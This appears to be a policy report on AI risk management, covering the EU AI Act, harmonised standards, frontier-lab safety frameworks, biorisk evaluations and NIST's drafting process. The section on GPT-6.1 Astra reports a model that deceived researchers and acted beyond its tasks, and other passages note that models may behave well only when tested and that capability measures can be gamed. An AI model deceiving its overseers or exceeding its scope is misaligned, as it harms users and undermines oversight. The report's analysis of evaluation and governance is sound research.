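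Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The exam company would still choose its own limit for false flags, though it would have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice. If comparable products flagged 0.2 per cent of honest students, a limit of 1 per cent would be hard to defend.

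Progress has been slow. The drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The draft for public enquiry is dated May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July as the closing date. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a later national consultation, from 11 September to 11 November, in *AI Risk Management* (2026). As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result.

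CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure for AI standards that may save time by skipping the final vote after a positive enquiry. The drafters would then address the comments in the next version, so a provider could build its process around a text that the drafters already knew might need corrections.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

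European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but they wrote a separate management standard, EN 18286, for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published to support the Act. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

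The two standards have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation control its use of AI according to objectives and risk criteria it sets itself. The Act is a product safety law that protects the people a system affects. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" in the European standard means compliance with the whole Act. The draft on risk management likewise states that it is not for managing risks to organisations.

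ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies, but the organisation can then accept a risk for its own reasons. The exam company might find that eye tracking causes most of its false flags, keep the feature because universities like it, and have a manager sign the decision. An auditor could still find the process in order. Under Article 9, the company would have to reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, even if a manager had accepted it.

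A certified company can still reuse much of its work. According to BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the European standard maps the Act's obligations to an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system.

### Whether rights can be treated as risks

Some legal scholars object that Article 9 treats violations of rights like product defects, which a company can count, reduce and eventually accept. In the exam example, each honest student has a 0.6 per cent chance of a false flag, so over 98,000 honest exams the software is practically certain to flag somebody wrongly. Rights belong to individuals, so the benefit to others of catching 1,500 cheats does not compensate a student who loses a degree by mistake.

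Severity is also hard to compare. A safety engineer can rank a bruise below a broken leg, but there is no accepted scale for comparing the filming of a student's bedroom with discrimination against a disabled student. The company that profits from selling the software also decides whether the remaining interference with students' rights is acceptable, whereas courts normally make such judgements after hearing from both sides.

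One reply is that the law already allows limits on most rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban restricts freedom of expression, and the regulation's preamble applies this test to defend the restriction as narrow and proportionate.

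Even that ban depends partly on likelihood. A provider whose image generator has other purposes breaks the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of generating them. Legislators could hardly have avoided relying on likelihood, since no provider can prove that a general image generator will never produce such an image.

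A court assessing proportionality, however, asks whether a less intrusive method would have worked and whether the interference goes too far for the people who suffer it, rather than averaging the harm across everyone. It would not approve discrimination against disabled students just because the overall error rate was low. The reply therefore shows that rights can be weighed against other interests, but not that multiplying likelihood by severity is the right way to weigh them.

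Defenders can also point out that refusing to measure errors would not prevent them. Human invigilators accuse innocent students too, and usually nobody records how often. The company in the example discovered a possible disadvantage for students with a tic or tremor only because it measured their error rate separately. Passing the test does not make discrimination lawful, and a student could still bring a claim under other laws.

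The draft standard's annex on fundamental rights is an attempt to accommodate the objection. According to the contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the annex covers who has a legal duty to respect these rights, how the protection of a right varies, and how to judge the extent of an interference with it. This is better than asking engineers to score discrimination from 1 to 5. But the annex is only informative, so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

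The objection is a convincing reason not to use a low average to justify harm to particular people, but a much weaker reason not to estimate how often the harm occurs. A careful provider would first ask a lawyer whether the interference is permissible at all, then set separate limits for each affected group. It would also make sure wrongly flagged students have a quick way to challenge the result, because some students will be wrongly flagged even under a very low limit.

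### Why the duty starts in 2027 and 2028

Under the original Act, Article 9 would have applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The amendment of 8 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators wrote in the preamble that they did this mainly because standards and guidance were late and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. They concluded that keeping the original date would have significantly raised the cost of compliance.

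In November 2025, the Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready (*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss). Providers can now plan around a definite date, but if prEN 18228 is late again, the exam company will have to comply without it.

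Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give Brussels more time. That fairly describes the delay for the exam company, whose duties under Article 9 stay the same. For some manufacturers, the amendment changes more than the deadline. It moves AI in machinery to the separate machinery law, which the Commission must update with comparable requirements by 2 August 2028. It also narrows the meaning of "safety component", so a feature that only adds convenience does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people or property.

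The delay also increases the number of systems that may escape the duty. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. If the exam company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without complying with Article 9. The company then has a reason to postpone improvements that would make the software fairer, because a significant design change would end the exemption. The preamble does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change.

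## Frameworks for the most capable models

Developers of the strongest models, which the industry calls frontier models, manage the worst risks mainly through capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards or stop. Developers use thresholds because they can't count past cases of a harm such as a language model helping someone start a pandemic, which as far as anyone knows has never happened, the way the exam company can count how often its software flags honest students.

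### Why developers rely on thresholds

The public has had capable chatbots for about four years without such a catastrophe. That record is too short to show that the risk is low, since the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly probability is still about 53 per cent. Most of the record also comes from models much weaker than today's.

Testers have a better chance of finding out whether a model has an ability that a catastrophe would require. If a model can't help a novice make a weapon, releasing it leaves the risk from novices roughly where it was. The reverse does not hold, because a developer that finds the ability still doesn't know how many people would try to use it. Developers respond with safeguards, and the decision usually runs through five steps:

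1. Risk scenario: staff describe how a catastrophe could happen. For example, people with an ordinary science degree might use a model to make a known biological weapon.
2. Threshold: they state what a model would have to be able to do for this to become a serious concern.
3. Evaluation: testers look for that ability, using written questions, expert graders or trials with volunteers. They have to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, because an attacker would try to do the same.
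4. Safeguards: if the model has the ability, or may have it, the developer adds filters, vets users, watches for misuse and protects the model's weights from theft.
5. Decision: managers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

A restricted release can apply different safeguards to different users of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

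### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all follow this sequence, with different triggers and different people in charge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
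| What triggers action | Thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some fields |
| What it publishes | A Risk Report every three to six months, safety goals, and test results for new models | Test results and safeguards for major releases | Model cards and reports on its framework tests |

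OpenAI's framework is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduces tracked levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate measures once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. It also raises the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

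Anthropic's policy changed the most. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

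Some commitments to delay remain, but only for models that cross the automated research threshold, and only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Anthropic may also argue that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

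### The safety chapter of the EU code

Two sets of public rules now build on these company policies. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider can show that it meets the duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary. The chapter sets out these steps:

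1. The provider writes a framework that defines risk tiers and says in advance which are acceptable.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, and estimating probability and severity. The estimates may be numbers or descriptions.
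4. It compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.
5. It sends a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before release.
6. After release it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has five days to report the theft of a model's weights and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

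The provider also has to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or it cannot find any evaluators. It chooses its own limit for acceptable risk, as providers do under Article 9. Unlike with a company policy, a regulator sees the reasoning, including parts that the public may not see. A provider that breaches its duties under the Act also risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

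### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they choose safeguards, when they use outside assessors, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

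For each new frontier model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The developer also reports critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident or let the state block a model's release. It works by legally requiring companies to keep their published promises, which also gives them a reason to promise less.

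Developers can keep their legal compliance framework separate from their voluntary policy. Anthropic covers SB 53, the California law, in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for SB 53 and the EU code, and describes some of its internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements. A company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy might therefore not violate SB 53, although the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

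### A trial with 153 novices

The evaluation step is the hardest to do well. For misuse, testers want to measure "uplift", which is how much more likely people are to succeed with a model than with the tools they already have. A model that answers every biology question correctly may provide no uplift if users could have found the answers online, or if they would still fail at the practical work.

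Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups and gave them a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group of 77 could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

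The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial had too few successes to rule out an important effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly four-fifths to almost a threefold increase. A trial would need about 700 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6 to 12 per cent. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, and a combined analysis put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

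A trial like this provides the most direct kind of evidence available, but the evidence soon goes out of date. The trial took a summer, the results appeared the following February, and by then developers had released stronger models. The participants were also novices with no wish to harm anyone, so the results reveal little about what a well-funded team of specialists could do with a newer model, which is what Anthropic had to judge in November.

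### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, can "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people) the project would otherwise need.

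Nobody can test this directly without attempting to create such a weapon. Anthropic instead had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on substitute problems. One concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
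- Of the 16 participants on each problem, 13 and 14 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The results support this if the threshold is about replacing rare experts. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times faster. But a team needs a specialist as much as before if it still can't tell a good idea from a poor one, even when it reads the literature seven times faster.

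The evidence is less reassuring about the next model. The time saved nearly doubled between two models released within two months of each other, and Anthropic relied on the model's remaining weaknesses, which the next one may not have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gave the same kind of reason in September, noting that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Unlike a provider under Article 9, Anthropic does not have to set that number beforehand. It stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. That is a fair reason to let experts weigh all the evidence, but outsiders then can't easily check that the standard stayed the same from one model to the next.

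The decision on whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2 mattered less than one might expect. If it had, Anthropic planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The plan did not call for cancelling the release, and the company had already expanded the biological safeguards on its recent models. For comparison, the industry-wide recommendation at this level is security that can probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing a model.

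### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

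A tendency to deceive is different from the abilities in OpenAI's three tracked categories. A capability threshold applies to what a model could do for someone who misuses it, but GPT-6.1 Astra's failings could have harmed customers who used it properly. More independence would have made those failings more harmful, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can do more damage in a long, unsupervised task.

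The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product because of its own test results. A failed test of this kind also deserves more weight than a pass, since a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during it. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "the bar" how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had set the bar beforehand. A company may also keep using a model internally after cancelling its release.

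### Putting a number on a catastrophe

Some researchers try to estimate the probabilities that thresholds leave out, for example by asking experts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, but fell to 0.4 per cent if models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA were screened.

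The ratio is more useful than the figures because it suggests that the safeguards would help considerably. Even ten years without such an epidemic would be little evidence of which figure is right. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model from 2025 already had.

A scenario model breaks the estimate into parts. In this example, with invented figures, a company wants to know how much a new model adds to the yearly risk of a biological attack:

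| Quantity | Middle estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Increase in that chance with the model | 100% | 33% to 300% |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | 10% | 2% to 50% |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives 1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. If the four quantities are independent, each range covers 95 per cent of the possibilities, and each quantity is as likely to be half its middle estimate as double it, the added risk could be from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 33. Even if we knew exactly how well the safeguards work, the added risk could still be about 20 times higher or lower than its middle estimate.

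The average over these possibilities is about 1 in 220, much higher than the middle estimate, because a few very bad possibilities pull it up. A company with a tolerance of 1 in 500 would approve the model based on the middle estimate but reject it based on the average. The average is the better guide when the harm is measured in lives, but few managers would be comfortable cancelling a product based on four guesses. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

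Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) mostly expresses likelihood in words. It calls unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely" and developers "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. This avoids false precision, but readers can't combine the two claims or compare the result with a risk tolerance. If "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 per cent, which most industries would consider enormous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk. They can, which is a reason to estimate the risk with and without each measure, as Williams and colleagues did.

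### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies can revise the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, six months before it judged Mythos 5.2. In July it clarified its threshold for automated research, which depends partly on AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Under the new wording, a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In November METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who reports the estimate, thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

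Anthropic replies that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement rather than a steady pace, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". This account of the threshold's purpose is reasonable, but less convincing because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models. Small lapses have followed the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls it found in its first year under the policy, including a set of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

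OpenAI faces a related complaint. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking, but objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it never states how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that only eight include conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy is among the eight, though the company has since loosened its conditions.

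The companies' main answer is disclosure and outside review. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2's research abilities before release without payment, although Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, though Anthropic's trust can also ask for one. Anthropic concedes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

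Anthropic's own conduct also weakens the argument that a company can't reasonably stop alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can still train models and use them internally during such a pause, so it gives up less than it would under the pause in development that the 2023 policy envisaged.

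### Sudden changes and gameable measures

Thresholds work best if ability grows gradually, so that each model gives some warning about the next. Mowshowitz expects that at some point a model's ability in biology will jump suddenly, and doubts that Anthropic's method will catch this in advance. Anthropic lists sudden change among the limitations of its misalignment assessment. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are one response, since they start the extra work earlier. They help when ability grows quickly, but not when a model jumps past both levels at once.

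A safety margin has a similar weakness. Anthropic once tried to keep a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between its tests and the dangerous level of capability. It dropped the buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to predict confidently how large the gap should be. A developer that cannot measure the margin has to rely on safeguards already in place when capabilities jump, which is a good reason to apply them before test results require it.

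Developers can also influence the measurements. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, and METR found that only seven of the twelve policies addressed elicitation. The problem would grow if companies agreed to limit how capable their models could become. OpenAI's leaders proposed such limits on 30 November, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

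Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, gives a single number and has tracked the general ability of language models for years. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI on the problem. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

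The last point is the most serious, because practice of this kind can make a model much better at writing software or running a laboratory project without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models with the same perplexity, and would have a new incentive to train them this way. Testing models on difficult tasks that their developers have never seen would be harder to game, but somebody outside the companies would have to write the tasks, keep them secret and replace them as models improved.

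## How the frameworks are drafted and who takes part

A company can write its own safety framework without consulting anyone. Public bodies and standards committees usually show a draft to outsiders before finishing it, partly because the drafters cannot foresee every harm. NIST acknowledged in its March 2022 draft that people who measure harm to a population may not realise that some groups experience it differently. For example, an engineer might test a telephone company's voice menu on hundreds of recordings and never notice that it hangs up on callers who stammer, a fault those callers could quickly point out.

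Voluntary guidance also needs organisations that are willing to use it. When NIST (2021) first asked the public for advice on its framework, Elham Tabassi, who led the work, said she hoped a collaborative process would encourage wide adoption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023) notes that following the framework gives a company no formal legal protection, but could be evidence that it acted in good faith. A company that might rely on this defence has a reason to take part in the drafting, because it would prefer a framework it can easily follow. Drafters who want companies to accept the text therefore have to decide which objections reveal a real problem and which would only weaken the guidance if they were acted on.

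### Who decides on the final text

In a consultation, outsiders comment and the drafting body decides. Under consensus voting, committee members negotiate a text until no important group still strongly opposes it, and then vote. In a shared decision, the people affected must agree before the text takes effect. German employers, for instance, generally need the agreement of a works council elected by employees before they introduce software that monitors staff. None of the frameworks in this table gives affected people that power.

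| Framework | Who writes it | How outsiders take part | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Three agencies | Agencies plan to ask for information on AI | The agencies |
| FDA guidance on change plans | FDA staff | Comments on drafts | FDA |
| NIST framework | NIST staff | Comments and workshops | NIST |
| Singapore's framework for agents | IMDA staff | Comments, which led to a revision | IMDA |
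| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee | Through national standards bodies | National bodies, by vote |
| EU AI Act | The Commission proposes, legislators amend | Consultations and lobbying | Parliament and member states |
| European standards for the Act | A European committee | Through national bodies, and a public enquiry | National bodies, by vote |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | Comments and meetings | The Commission and member states assess it |
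| Company frameworks | Company staff | As the company chooses | The company |

By these definitions, NIST's process was a consultation, although NIST calls it "consensus-driven". Nobody outside the agency voted on the text or could block it.

### From NIST's first request to version 1.0

NIST took 18 months to write the framework. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) and the drafts themselves give the main dates:

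| Date | What NIST published or held | Deadline for comments |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | 15 September, extended from 19 August |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop | |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft, with a workshop on 29–31 March | 29 April |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with a workshop on 18–19 October | 29 September |
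| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 | |

More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, according to NIST (2023). NIST put the comments online, so anyone can compare them with what it wrote next.

Some changes were substantial. The initial draft sorted the qualities of a trustworthy system into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. It put managing bias in the second group and fairness in the third, although the two are hard to separate. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, asked NIST to clarify how risks differed from characteristics. The second draft replaced the three groups with a single list of seven characteristics. ITI, a technology industry association, was pleased that this draft included some of its earlier suggestions.

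NIST did not accept every comment. A reviewer at the consulting firm Avanade commented on the second draft that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan, and that a system cannot itself be accountable, though an organisation can be accountable for it. NIST kept both "privacy-enhanced" and "accountable" in version 1.0.

### What became of UC Berkeley's comments

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, commented at all four stages. They wanted the framework to cover both general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks, and catastrophic risks to society. In their first submission (UC Berkeley, 2021), they asked NIST to define "societal-scale" issues to include global catastrophic risks as well as risks to democracy and human rights.

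NIST's December 2021 concept paper mentioned catastrophic risks and the need to align increasingly powerful systems with human intentions. The passage on risk thresholds in the March 2022 draft was less specific. It acknowledged that some risks might be unacceptable, which would raise the question of whether to build or use the system at all, but it did not mention catastrophes or call for work to stop.

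The second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) included an early version of its advice to stop work where harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep this passage and pointed out that an older NIST guide on information security already had a rating for catastrophic effects. NIST kept the passage in version 1.0 with small changes. Imminent harm now has to be "significant", and the condition for resuming work changed from having "mitigated" the risks to having "managed" them.

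The record does not show whether Berkeley's researchers got the passage into the framework. They sent their comments on the initial draft on 28 April 2022. A day later, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also asked NIST to put more emphasis on unlikely but severe risks, "especially catastrophic risks to society". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, raised catastrophic and unacceptable risks in its comments on the same draft. NIST had already mentioned the subject in the concept paper and may have intended to return to it anyway.

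The requests may not have been independent either. Barrett, who led the Berkeley submissions, had offered in an online forum to discuss comments with others working on AI safety. This was not improper, and it probably improved the comments. But an agency that receives the same request from three organisations can't tell from the number alone whether they found the gap separately.

Smaller edits provide better evidence, because the Berkeley researchers proposed exact words:

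| Passage | Second draft | What Berkeley asked for | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience | "unexpected or adversarial use" | "use (or abuse/misuse)" | "use (or abuse or misuse)" |
| Safety testing | "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed", so that testing clearly comes before launch | "The AI system to be deployed" |
| MAP 1.1, purpose | Little on uses beyond the intended one | Other potentially beneficial uses | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" |
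| MEASURE 1.1, choice of measurements | The most significant risks | All identified risks | Starts with the most significant, and documents what is not measured |
| MANAGE 1.3, responses | The most significant risks | All identified risks | Risks "deemed high priority" |

The first row is the most convincing. Both NIST drafts contained the phrase about adversarial use without the words in brackets, which appeared after Berkeley proposed them. Someone else could have suggested the same words, but two commenters are much less likely to propose the same bracketed wording than to share a worry about catastrophes. NIST does not appear to have published its reasons for accepting or rejecting individual comments, so even here Berkeley's influence is an inference.

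The last two rows concern which risks an organisation should measure and respond to. NIST's initial draft called for responses to all "enumerated" risks, but NIST later narrowed this to the most significant ones. The Berkeley researchers objected that several lesser risks might be cheap to fix, and that an organisation should at least decide what to do about each of them. NIST largely accepted their argument for measurement but not for responses. A company that follows version 1.0 may therefore have to record that it hasn't measured a minor risk, but MANAGE 1.3 doesn't call for a plan to respond to it.

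Berkeley's larger request had less success. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) had also urged NIST to consider general-purpose systems in every part of the framework, but version 1.0 has no detailed guidance on them. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance and drafted some in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), which NIST listed as a reference in its draft Playbook. After NIST released version 1.0, they observed that the framework still mostly described catastrophic risk as a challenge and gave no detailed guidance on it, and they recommended a separate profile for general-purpose AI.

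NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 met part of the request but left out speculative risks. The profile may not have been a response to the request, because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and an executive order of October 2023 had instructed NIST to write guidance on generative AI.

The Berkeley case also suggests how much work it takes to influence a text. The researchers' last comment was 20 pages long, and they had written a separate guide that NIST could copy from. A tenants' association whose members keep losing flats because of a screening model may know a great deal about the harm, but it probably has no one who can propose new wording for MEASURE 2.5.

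### The White House instruction of July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. Its stated reason was that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI systems, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

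NIST had been moving in the opposite direction on at least one of these subjects. In *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had commented on both drafts, credited the agency with expanding the harms it covered to include risks to racial equity and with bringing more diverse voices into AI development. The instruction would undo some of what EPIC and others had welcomed.

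It is unclear how much NIST will delete. The executive summary of version 1.0 doesn't mention misinformation or climate change by name, but it refers to inequitable outcomes, sustainability and harm to the planet. NIST could remove a few phrases or reconsider whole subjects. If it removed the subcategory on fairness, an employer would have less guidance on checking whether its model rejects older applicants, though discrimination law would still apply.

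In the second draft, NIST promised to update the framework regularly "through an open, transparent process" to which all stakeholders could contribute. The White House plan's instruction to delete material from the framework is partly consistent with that promise. The White House was transparent in publishing the instruction with its reasons, and it had received more than 10,000 public comments before it wrote the plan. But it decided what should be removed before NIST had shown anyone a revised draft. Commenters can still advise NIST on how to make the deletions, but they cannot expect NIST to refuse to make them.

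A defender of the administration could make a good democratic argument for the government's authority to change its own guidance, because NIST is part of the executive branch, voters chose the president, and nobody elected the 240 organisations that commented. The practical objections remain that an organisation still faces a risk after NIST stops mentioning it, and that companies may be slower to adopt a framework whose contents could change after each election.

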